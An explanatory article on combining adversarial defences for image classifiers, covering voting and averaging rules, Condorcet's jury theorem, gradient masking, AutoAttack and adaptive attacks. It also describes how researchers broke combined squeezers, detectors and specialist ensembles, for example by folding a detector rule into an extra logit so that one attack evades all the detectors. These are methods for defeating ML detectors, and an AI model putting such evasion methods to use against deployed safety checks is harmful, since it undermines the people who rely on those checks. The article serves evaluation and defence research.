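# Combining adversarial defences: why voting and averaging often gain little, and what other combination rules achieve

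## What does it mean to combine adversarial defences, and how is the result tested?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately changed slightly, usually in a way people wouldn't notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. An adversarial defence makes such pictures harder to produce or less harmful. Combining defences means running several of them on the same picture and using a fixed rule to turn their outputs into one decision.

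CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, dog and frog. The best ordinary network labels 99.5% of its test pictures correctly, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). This figure is the network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered pictures it labels correctly, and it gives little idea of how the network performs under attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that small changes to the input can often reduce even a model of superhuman accuracy to the level of random guessing.

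A claim of robustness is meaningful only if it specifies which changes the attacker may make. The perturbation set of a picture x contains every valid picture z with d(x, z) ≤ ε, where d is a distance and ε is the attacker's budget. Under the ℓ∞ distance, d is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may change every value by up to ε. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Under the ℓ₂ distance, d is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the usual budget is 0.5. Neither set contains the other, since changing one pixel value by 0.4 is within the ℓ₂ budget but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget, and changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 is within the ℓ∞ budget but gives an ℓ₂ distance of about 1.7.

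A classifier is robust on a picture only if it correctly classifies everything in the perturbation set, including the original. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures for which this holds. In practice, testers report the share that the classifier still gets right under their attacks. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, Bunzel counts 98 CIFAR-10 entries for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with an average clean accuracy of 87.49% and an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust entry reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, so it still fails on about one picture in four under attack. Carlini and colleagues concede that budgets of this type match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

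### Kinds of defence, and the hope of combining them

Adversarial training teaches the network on attacked pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem inside another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, S for the allowed perturbations and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network becomes more wrong. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that attack.

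Input transformation alters the picture before the classifier sees it, to try to destroy the perturbation. One example is Xu and colleagues' feature squeezing, which *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) later examined. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels, or smooths the picture by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Randomisation adds chance when the classifier runs, for instance by transforming each picture at random, so that the attacker cannot know exactly which computation will run. Detection tries to flag suspicious pictures, which the system then declines to label. Feature squeezing can also serve as a detector. The system classifies the original and squeezed versions and flags the picture if the outputs differ by more than a threshold.

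The same defence shows why people combine defences. Reducing the colour levels removes small changes spread over many pixels, and median smoothing removes large changes to a few, so each should stop attacks that the other misses. Defences that tend to fail on different inputs or against different attacks are complementary. In *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, Jonas and Evans (2020) give the general principle that it should be harder to find an input that defeats two or more models at once than an input that defeats one.

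How much a combination of defended models can gain depends on how often its members fail on the same pictures. If three models each fail on 45% of attacked pictures, and their failures are independent, all three fail together on 0.45³ of the pictures, or about 9%. An ideal combiner that picked a correct model wherever one existed would then reach 91% robust accuracy (the selection ceiling). But adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture made to fool one model also fools another, so the overlap in failures has to be measured for each combination.

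### From several outputs to one decision

The models or detectors in a combination are called its members. For a given picture, member i computes a raw score zᵢ(k), called a logit, for every class k. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, pᵢ(k) = exp(zᵢ(k)) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ(j)), and the member votes for the class with the highest score. Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat and three members respond as follows, where we consider only three of the ten classes.

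| Member | Logits: cat, dog, frog | Probabilities: cat, dog, frog | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 0 | 0.909, 0.045, 0.045 | cat |
| B | 2, 0, 1 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | cat |
| C | 0, 9, 0 | 0.000, 1.000, 0.000 | dog |

Here, n is the number of members and v(k) is the number of votes for class k. The simple combination rules give the following decisions.

| Rule | Formula | Decision here |
|---|---|---|
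| Majority vote | the class with v(k) > n/2; abstain if there is none | cat, with 2 votes of 3 |
| Plurality vote | the class with the largest v(k), plus a rule for ties | cat |
| Probability averaging | the class with the largest (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(k) | cat, 0.52 against 0.38 for dog |
| Logit averaging | the class with the largest (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ(k) | dog, 3.00 against 1.67 for cat |
| Unanimity with abstention | the class with v(k) = n; abstain if there is none | abstain |

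The two kinds of averaging disagree because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a logit has no upper limit. When logits are averaged, member C's score of 9 outweighs the two correct members. Averaging probabilities limits C's influence but does not remove it. If A and B each had logits of 1, 0 and 0, they would still vote for cat, but the averaged probabilities would be 0.38 for cat and 0.47 for dog. Papers that report "averaging" do not always mean the same kind, and Jonas and Evans allow either.

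Majority and plurality voting give the same answer whenever one class has more than half the votes, but they can differ when no class does. If five members split their votes 2, 1, 1 and 1 among four classes, plurality returns the class with two votes and majority returns nothing.

### What the attacker knows

He et al. call an attacker static if they run existing attacks without knowing that a defence is in place. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the system, but may be able to send it pictures and observe the answers, or train a substitute model and rely on attacks against it transferring to the real system. A white-box attacker has the architecture and the weights. An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the particular defence, including the combination rule if defences are combined.

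Measured accuracy depends heavily on the attacker's access to the network. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network with the same seven-step method in three ways. The network classified 50.0% of pictures correctly when the attackers had full access to it, 64.2% when they made the pictures on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they made them on a copy with no adversarial training. Testing only with the last set of pictures would have made the network look almost unaffected by the attack.

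Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the whole defence works. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by sending queries. A defence may therefore hide the random values it draws afresh for each picture, but not its combination rule.

### Projected gradient descent, and how it fails

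Most testing starts from projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches the perturbation set for a picture with a high loss. For an ℓ∞ budget it works like this:

1. Pick a random starting picture inside the perturbation set of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, its sign gives the direction of change that makes the classifier more wrong.
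3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in that direction, so that the new picture is x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)).
4. Project the result back into the perturbation set by clipping any value that has moved more than ε from the original or out of the valid range. Then return to step 2 until the steps run out.

Attacks with more steps are usually stronger. The network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.3%. A one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 56.1%, and PGD reduced it to 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty.

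PGD uses gradients to find adversarial examples, and a defence can make those gradients useless without removing a single adversarial example, which is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on it. Some used operations with no usable derivative, some randomised the gradient, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. For operations with no usable derivative, the attacks ran the real system forwards and substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

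They also listed symptoms that should make a tester suspicious: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. A tester should also be suspicious if a larger budget doesn't make an attack succeed more often, or if an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some pictures.

Combinations are prone to this problem. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the vote count, so the gradient of a voted decision is zero nearly everywhere. PGD relies on that gradient, so running it directly on the voted output makes no progress, regardless of how robust the members are.

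### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two weaknesses in PGD. Its step size is fixed, and it usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient approaches zero when the network gives its predicted class a probability close to 1. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this, even though it changes none of the network's predictions.

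AutoAttack tests a defence with four attacks whose settings are fixed. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to a picture that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients. The defence fails on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 model, apparent robust accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the attack with the scale-free loss.

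AutoAttack became the common benchmark, but Croce and Hein offer it only as a minimal test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows why further testing is needed. It re-evaluated thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their own designers had already tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of every one using existing techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor proxy for misclassification, so even an attack that maximised it perfectly might not have caused an error.

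That can easily happen with a vote, as in the cat photograph example. An attacker who maximises the members' summed loss can increase it without limit by pushing member C further towards dog, while the vote stays at cat. A better attack would target A or B, since C is already wrong. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. A combination needs at least as much analysis, because the attacker must also study its rule.

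### What a robust accuracy figure means

Measuring true robust accuracy requires finding the worst picture in each perturbation set, which is usually infeasible for a large neural network. An attack may miss that picture, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound that a stronger attack may lower. When Croce and Hein re-tested 49 models with AutoAttack, accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases it was more than 10 percentage points lower.

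*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows the same gap, with one training method reaching 51.31% accuracy under fifty-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack at the same budget. RobustBench lists the best known accuracy for each defence beside the AutoAttack result, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, screens models for gradient masking before running the main attacks.

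*Playing it Safe* (2019) observes that a system that abstains on every picture is never wrong but is useless. The standard definition, set out by Tramèr (2021) in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, rules this out by requiring the system to label the clean picture correctly and to either label each altered version correctly or reject it.

Scores with and without rejection are not comparable. Tramèr proved that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier equally robust at ε/2, though one too slow to use. When the detector rejects a picture, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for a picture the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. A claim of 90% at 8/255 with rejection is therefore as strong as a claim of 90% at 4/255 without it. At the time, the best classifiers trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255.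 The results reported for 12 of the 14 published detectors he checked implied far more robustness than any classifier had achieved.

Testers should therefore report abstentions separately, for both clean and attacked pictures. Carlini and colleagues recommend a curve that shows how much clean accuracy is lost at each rejection threshold. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes another curve, which runs from counting every rejection as an error to allowing rejection of any altered picture. Reporting abstentions separately is essential for a combination, because the combination rule determines what an attacker achieves by fooling only some of the members. Under unanimity, an attacker must move all three members to the same wrong class to get a wrong label, but needs to move only one to leave the cat photograph unlabelled.

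## Why can voting and averaging waste what complementary defences offer?

Defences that fail on different pictures are easy to find. *CAT* (2023) compared two CIFAR-10-style defences, ordinary adversarial training and a variant called TRADES. The two kinds of network had similar robust accuracy, yet each correctly classified some adversarial examples that fooled the other. The difficulty is using these differences to classify correctly without knowing the true label. A vote discards a correct answer whenever only a minority of the networks give it, and an average can give one confident but wrong network more influence than two correct but less confident ones.

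### Four conditions on one picture

A picture x has correct label y and perturbation set P, and the attacker may submit any picture z in P. Four conditions describe how well the n members, f₁ to fₙ, cover P between them.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| A | One member is correct on the whole perturbation set | there is an i such that fᵢ(z) = y for every z in P |
| B | At every point, some member is correct | for every z in P there is an i such that fᵢ(z) = y |
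| V | At every point, more than half of the members are correct | for every z in P, fᵢ(z) = y for more than n/2 of the members |
| M | More than half of the members are each correct on the whole perturbation set | for more than n/2 of the members, fᵢ(z) = y for every z in P |

A and B differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every". Under A, the same member is right whichever altered picture the attacker chooses, while under B the correct member may change from one altered picture to the next. M differs from V in the same way.

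The selection ceiling is the share of pictures for which B holds. A majority vote is right on the whole perturbation set exactly when V holds, while a plurality vote can sometimes be right even when V fails. M is the robust majority.

A implies B, since a member that is correct everywhere is correct at each point. M implies V, since the same robust members form a majority at each point, and V implies B, since a correct majority includes at least one correct member. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves that a robust majority gives a robust vote for language models with a fixed set of verdicts. His theorem requires the robust members to agree on a verdict, but that verdict need not be correct, so the theorem also covers wrong votes that no attack can change.

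A and V do not imply each other. Suppose one of three members is correct on all of P, and the other two mistake the same altered cat for a dog. A holds, but the vote fails on that picture. Now suppose each member is wrong on exactly one altered picture, a different one for each member. At least two members are correct at every point, so V holds and the vote is robust, but A fails because no member is correct on all of P.

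The conditions can hold on very different shares of the pictures. In the earlier example, three members each fail on 45% of pictures, and their failures are independent. Here, a member fails on a picture if anything in the perturbation set fools it. At least one member is then robust on about 91% of pictures, so the selection ceiling is at least that high. At least two are robust on 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 + 0.55³ of them, or 57.5%. The vote is certain to be robust only on that 57.5%, 2.5 percentage points more than a single member achieves. It may be robust on more if the altered pictures that fool one member tend not to fool the others.

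Each condition needs its own test. Checking the members one at a time and counting the robust ones tests M. Jonas and Evans point out that this count gives a valid lower bound on the robustness of a majority vote but underestimates it, and they found the bound almost useless when there are many members. A tester can overestimate the selection ceiling by attacking each member separately and then checking whether some other member gets the resulting picture right, because this can miss a picture that fools all of them. Finding such a picture requires attacking all the members together.

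### Three defences against three attacks

Suppose three attacks each alter a cat photograph in a different way, and any defence that fails outputs "dog". In the table below, each defence stops one attack.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | cat | dog | dog |
| Defence 2 | dog | cat | dog |
| Defence 3 | dog | dog | cat |
| Majority vote | dog | dog | dog |
| Ideal selection | cat | cat | cat |

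The three defences complement each other perfectly, since each is right on a different third of the attacks. Ideal selection, which picks the right defence for each attack, is therefore always right. The vote is never right, because only one defence is correct on any attack and the other two outvote it.

If each defence stops two attacks, the vote does much better.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Joint attack |
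|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | dog | cat | cat | dog |
| Defence 2 | cat | dog | cat | dog |
| Defence 3 | cat | cat | dog | cat |
| Majority vote | cat | cat | cat | dog |
| Ideal selection | cat | cat | cat | cat |

The vote is right against all three of the original attacks, although each defence is right against only two. If the defences failed independently at the same rate, the vote would be right 74% of the time. In *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003) showed that voting gains most from this arrangement, in which every pair of members has the same negative dependence. They also found that negative dependence is not straightforwardly related to accuracy. In both tables, the correlation between any two defences' failures against the three original attacks is −0.5, yet the vote goes from always wrong to always right because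 each defence is right more often.

Attacks 1 to 3 each fool a single defence. An attacker who knows that the system takes a vote will look for a picture that fools two defences at once, as in the last column. The first three columns cover only three pictures, so they cannot rule out such an attack. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, each of the 3,072 pixel values can take up to 17 levels, and the perturbation set contains every combination of them. If any picture in that set fools two defences at once, V fails and the vote gets the photograph wrong, while ideal selection may still get it right.

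Counting correct answers gives a general limit on voting. If n members are each right on a share c of the attacked pictures, they give nc correct answers per picture on average. A majority vote needs at least ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 correct answers to get a picture right (⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down), so it can be right on a share of at most nc / (⌊n/2⌋ + 1), which is always less than 2c. Ideal selection needs only one correct answer per picture, so its limit is nc, or 100% if that is smaller. With five members that are each right on 20% of attacked pictures, selection could in principle reach 100%, while a majority vote could be right on at most a third.

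A vote errs only where at least half of its members err, so its error rate is at most twice their average error rate. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls this the first-order bound and notes as a weakness that it ignores correlations between the members. The bound doesn't assume independence, so it also holds under attack, but the error rates must then be measured on the pictures that the attacker sends against the vote. These rates are higher than those on pictures aimed at one member. On the joint attack above, two of the three defences are wrong, so the bound exceeds 100%.

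Voting leaves much of the available accuracy unused even when nobody is attacking. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested 30 language models on multiple-choice questions and formed every possible group of two, three or four. In every group, a perfect selector, choosing one member for each question, would have beaten the best single member. Among the 4,060 groups of three, a majority vote beat the best member in only 9.98%. That comparison favours the best member, because Kim chose it using the test questions. When Kim chose it on half of the questions and tested on the other half, the figure rose to 18.71%. Part of the shortfall comes from groups in which two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. The percentages do not carry over to image defences, because Kim tested language models without an attacker, but they show that a vote may not help even when perfect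 selection would achieve high accuracy.

### When averaging loses to voting, and when it wins

Unlike voting, averaging probabilities takes account of how confident each member is. Whether this helps depends on which members are confident. In the table below, all three members split their probability between the correct class and the same wrong class.

| Probability of the correct class, by member | Average | Decision by averaging | Decision by voting |
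|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.02 | 0.37 | wrong | right |
| 0.95, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.62 | right | wrong |

In the first row, two members are correct by a small margin and the third is almost certain of the wrong class. The average probability for the wrong class is 0.63, so averaging picks it even though two of the three members are correct. In the second row, only one member is correct, but it is confident enough that averaging picks the right class when the vote does not.

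If two of three members give the correct class probability p and the third gives it 0, the average exceeds one half only if p is above 0.75. In general, k correct members out of n need p > n/(2k). Three correct members out of five need more than 0.83, and 51 out of 101 need more than 0.99. A narrow majority always wins a vote, but under averaging it is safe only if its members give the correct class a probability close to 1. If logits are averaged instead, no level of confidence is enough, because logits have no upper limit.

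Ordinary attacks tend to create the situation in the first row. Pushing p from 0.55 down to 0.02 in one weak member raises that member's cross-entropy loss, −ln p, from 0.6 to 3.9. Most of that drop in p makes no difference to a vote, as in the earlier cat example, but it can make an average wrong even while the other two members stay correct.

The second row supports averaging only if confident members are right more often than hesitant ones. That may hold on unaltered pictures, but an attacker tries to make members confidently wrong. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) states that earlier work which blended probabilities or logits failed to improve robustness, and proposes a majority vote over members that are already robust. The two rows show that neither rule is better on every picture, so a comparison has to specify the members and the attack.

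### Why Condorcet's jury theorem does not apply

The usual mathematical argument for voting is older than computers. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two options by majority. As the encyclopedia article *Jury Theorems* sets out, his theorem makes two assumptions about the voters, competence and independence. If each of n voters is right with probability p > ½, n is odd, and the errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

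Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i voters out of n. This probability approaches 1 as n grows. With p = 0.55, it is 57.5% for three voters and about 84% for 101. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, connect it to a well-known result in machine learning, that many weak classifiers can be turned into one of arbitrarily high accuracy.

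Under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding independent voters makes a majority vote more accurate if each voter is right more than half the time. Defended classifiers may not meet this condition, since the average CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is right only slightly more than half the time under attack, and some models fall below half. Below half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each voter is right 45% of the time, a majority of three independent voters is right 42.5% of the time and a majority of 101 about 16%.

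Independence fails even without an attacker. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), writing about democracy, call the theorem inapplicable in its current form because real voters violate this assumption. In their replacement theorem, large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) finds a similar limit for language models, assuming that a hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the question, affects all of them. If each model has accuracy α and the hidden factor produces a correlation of ρ, the error rate of the vote approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ) as the number of models grows, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With α = 0.55 and ρ = 0.25, the vote's accuracy approaches only about 60%, and with ρ = 1 the vote is no more accurate than a single model.

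An attacker causes a deeper problem than correlation. Condorcet's theorem gives the probability that a majority is right on a case drawn by chance, but an attacker chooses the case. If three members are each wrong on 10% of the altered versions of a photograph, and their errors are independent, two or more are wrong on 2.8% of the versions and the vote is right on the other 97.2%. An attacker who can try 100 unrelated versions still has a 94% chance of finding one on which the vote is wrong. Real altered versions are related, since similar pictures tend to produce similar outputs, but a real attacker can also do far better than guessing by following the gradient. Robust accuracy depends on the worst picture in the perturbation set, and even independent errors coincide somewhere in a large enough set.

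Even so, the theorem keeps appearing in arguments for combining defences. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) considers votes over models drawn from a Rashomon set, a collection of different models that are all nearly as accurate as the best one. It suggests that the failures of sufficiently diverse models on a given adversarial input might be treated as largely independent, and proves that the chance of the vote failing then falls exponentially with the number of models. It adds similar bounds for correlated models. But the argument concerns how the other models respond to an input made by attacking the best single model. An attack on the vote itself would search for an input on which many of the models fail together, so their failure rates on the earlier input would no longer be relevant.

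A version of the theorem still holds if the assumptions concern whole perturbation sets instead of single pictures. Maloyan shows that if each member is correct on an entire perturbation set with probability ρ > ½, and these events are independent across members, then the vote is robust with at least the probability that Condorcet's formula gives for ρ. This is the robust-majority calculation that gave 57.5% above. It is valid whatever the attacker does, because no perturbation in the set can fool a member that is correct on all of it. But the assumptions are much stronger, since each member must be robust on more than half of the pictures, and a picture that is hard for one member to defend must not be more likely to be hard for the others.

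### Two members that disagree with equal confidence

The attacker can also leave a combination without enough information to decide. For example, on altered pictures of a cat and a dog, one of two members might give cat a probability of 0.9 and dog 0.1 both times, while the other gives cat 0.1 and dog 0.9. One member is right on each picture, so ideal selection gets both right.

Voting gives a tie of one vote each, and averaging gives 0.5 for each class. The same problem affects any symmetric rule, meaning one whose decision depends only on the members' outputs and stays the same when the members swap outputs. Such a rule receives the same two outputs for the cat and for the dog, so it must make the same decision for both, and at least one of the decisions is wrong. Breaking ties in favour of cat mislabels the dog, a coin toss gets each picture right half of the time, and abstaining leaves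 both unlabelled.

Dropping the symmetry helps if the same member is right both times, because the rule can then favour that member. But suppose member 1 answers cat on both pictures and member 2 answers dog on both. The two pictures then produce the same outputs in the same order, so no deterministic rule that uses only the outputs can get both right. It would need more information, for instance from the picture itself. The selection ceiling assumes that the combiner always chooses correctly, but the members' outputs may not contain enough information for that.

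Two complementary defences are particularly hard to combine by voting. Kim notes that a two-member majority vote can never beat the better member, because a majority of two requires both. An attacker also needs to fool only one member, by making it as confident in a wrong class as the other is in the right one.

### The Synergy-of-Experts argument

*Synergy-of-Experts* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that adversarial training demands more of a network than ordinary training, because the network must be right on a whole neighbourhood of each picture. A small network runs out of capacity and leaves some altered pictures misclassified. Several networks could each specialise in pictures that the others get wrong, but under a vote more than half of them must learn to handle the same altered pictures, which uses up capacity that could have gone to other pictures. The paper therefore proposes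 choosing one member for each input, so that a correct minority can still be used, and training the members together with a confidence estimate that makes the choice.

The capacity argument agrees with the counting limit above, under which a vote can never be right on twice as many attacked pictures as its average member, while selection has no such limit. The argument is slightly overstated for the paper's rule, which picks the class with the most votes. With many classes, the correct class can win with fewer than half of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. But an attacker who knows the rule has good reason to push the fooled members towards the same wrong class, so this exception offers little protection.

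The importance of capacity also depends on the size of the networks. *Appendix of Synergy-of-experts* (2022) compares the proposed system with a single network of the same depth and finds that the system's advantage in clean accuracy falls from 2.0 percentage points with 2 layers to 0.6 with 20. These results support the claim that larger networks gain less from dividing the task among several networks, but they do not measure how much capacity robustness requires.

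Cui and colleagues claim formally that selecting the "best-performing" member is at least as accurate as voting. They define this member, for a given picture, as the one with the lowest loss on the correct label. They argue that whenever the vote is right, at least one member is right, so the best-performing member is right. The last step fails with more than two classes and cross-entropy loss. Suppose that two members give the three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, where the first class is correct, and a third member gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first two members win the vote with the correct answer. The third has the lowest loss because it gives the correct class a higher probability than the others do, but it chooses the second class. The claim holds for two classes. It also holds for any number of classes if "best-performing" means a correct member wherever there is one, which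 reduces the claim to the statement that V implies B.

The appendix gives a separate example against averaging. Four clusters of points lie at the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners have the same label. No straight line separates the two labels, so no linear classifier can label all four clusters correctly. The average of several linear scores is also linear, so averaging fails too, but two linear members can solve the problem if the system chooses the right one for each point. This argument is correct for averaging, but the appendix describes averaging as a kind of voting, and the example does not extend to votes. Suppose the corners are at (±1, ±1), and the label is positive where the coordinates have the same sign. One member outputs "positive" when the coordinates add up to more than 1, another does so when they add up to less than −1, and a third always does. A majority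 vote of these three members labels all four clusters correctly.

The same confusion affects the evidence. According to the appendix, the competing systems in the experiments average their predictions. They also train their members differently from Synergy-of-Experts, so its reported advantage over them does not show how much accuracy would be lost if its own members voted.

The argument's most demanding assumption is that a system can find the best-performing member. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this requires the true label. They prove that the most confident member is the best-performing one, but they define confidence as the probability that a member gives to the true label, so the result follows almost directly from the definition. In use, the label is unknown, so each member has a small additional output that estimates this probability from the picture. An attacker can alter the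 picture to mislead that estimate too, and Cui and colleagues accept that it may be vulnerable to an attacker with full access to the system.

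## How do voted and averaged defences fare against an attacker who knows the rule?

Combined defences did poorly in their first systematic test. In 2017 He and colleagues tested whether several weak defences could form a strong one by attacking three combinations with full knowledge of the networks and the combination rule. They drew 100 random test pictures each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and dropped those the classifier already got wrong.

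A robust accuracy test fixes a budget and counts the pictures that survive. He and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change that would fool the system, using an optimiser to minimise

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · J(F(x′), y)

The first term keeps the altered picture x′ close to the original x. J is a penalty that falls as the logits F(x′) move towards the error the attacker wants, y is the label that defines this error, and the constant c balances the two terms. A stronger defence should force a larger average ℓ₂ distortion. The optimiser may miss a smaller change that would also work, so each distortion it finds is an upper bound on the distortion an attacker needs.

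### Joined squeezers and joined detectors

The combined version of feature squeezing compares the classifier's outputs on the original picture, the colour-reduced one and the smoothed one. Its score is the largest summed difference between any two of the three sets of probabilities. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy in telling clean pictures from adversarial ones when attackers did not know about the defence. The adaptive attack fooled the network and escaped the detector on every picture. The table gives the average distortion it needed.

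| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colour levels alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, as a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Fooling the combination took 23% more distortion than fooling its stronger part on MNIST, but 36% less on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is odd. A picture must get similar probabilities in all three versions to pass the combined detector, so most pictures that pass should also fool the colour-reduced version by itself. The figure of 0.945 for colour reduction alone is therefore probably too high. Rounding colours removes the gradient, so the attack on colour reduction alone followed the gradient of the unprotected network and depended on finding, by chance, pictures that still worked after rounding. The combined attack also used the gradient of the smoothed version, and it found smaller changes. The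 MNIST figures come from the same kind of search, so the true gain there could be larger or smaller than 23%.

He and colleagues call all these distortions small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, a distortion of 0.601 changes each value by about 0.011, or just under three brightness steps out of 255. But 0.601 is nearly three times the distortion needed to fool the undefended network and slightly above the usual ℓ₂ budget of 0.5, so the defence might have shown some robust accuracy in a test with this attack at that budget. On MNIST, 4.76 is about 0.17 per pixel, which is harder to call small. The evidence is strongest on a narrower question, whether the combination clearly beats its best component.

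The second combination joined three detectors that were not designed to work together. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell attacked pictures from clean ones. Metzen and colleagues did the same but used the classifier's inner layers as input. Feinman and colleagues looked for pictures that produced activations in the classifier's last hidden layer unlike those from normal data. The joint system rejected a picture if any detector flagged it.

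The attackers built this rule into the network. They took D(x), the highest of the three detector scores, where a positive score means "adversarial", and gave the ten-class network an eleventh output equal to (D(x) + 1) times its largest logit. If any detector's score is positive, the eleventh output is the largest. An ordinary attack aimed at a wrong class among the original ten must therefore evade all three detectors at once. The attack's average distortion rose only from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three.

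To find out why, He and colleagues made pictures against one detector at a time and checked how often these also fooled the others.

| Pictures made against | Fool Gong | Fool Metzen | Fool Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Attacks transfer unevenly between the detectors. Pictures that fool Gong's detector almost always fool Feinman's too, but only about one in five of those that fool Feinman's also fool Gong's. Feinman's detector therefore adds little to a system that already contains either of the others. He et al. attribute the whole combination's weakness to transfer, and the table supports this explanation for Feinman's detector. Transfer explains less about the other two, since only about half of the pictures made against one fooled the other. These rates are for attacks aimed at a single detector. The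 joint attack targeted the detectors together and needed little extra distortion, so even moderate transfer rates can make a combination look safer than it is.

### Specialists that have to agree

Abbasi and Gagné designed the third combination, specialists+1, to make it hard for an attacker to get all the relevant networks to agree on a wrong label. For each of the K classes, they split the full set of classes into those that networks most often mistake it for under a simple attack and the rest. They train one specialist network on each part, giving 2K specialists, and a generalist on all K classes. With ten digits there are 21 networks, and 11 of them are trained on any given digit. If all 11 choose that digit, the system accepts it. Otherwise the system takes a majority vote and flags the picture as suspicious if the winner's share of the votes is low.

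He and colleagues chose a wrong digit at random for each MNIST picture and minimised the sum of the penalties over all the networks that know that digit. Summing the penalties suits this rule because the attacker has to fool all of those networks. The attack succeeded on every picture, with unanimous agreement on the wrong digit and an average distortion of 2.50, which was 81.2% more than for a single network. This comparison probably overstates the ensemble's advantage, because the single-network figure of 1.38 appears to come from an attack that could choose whichever wrong digit was easiest to reach. For the 33 pictures whose random target was a digit often confused with the true one, the average distortion was 1.86, or 35% more than the single-network figure.

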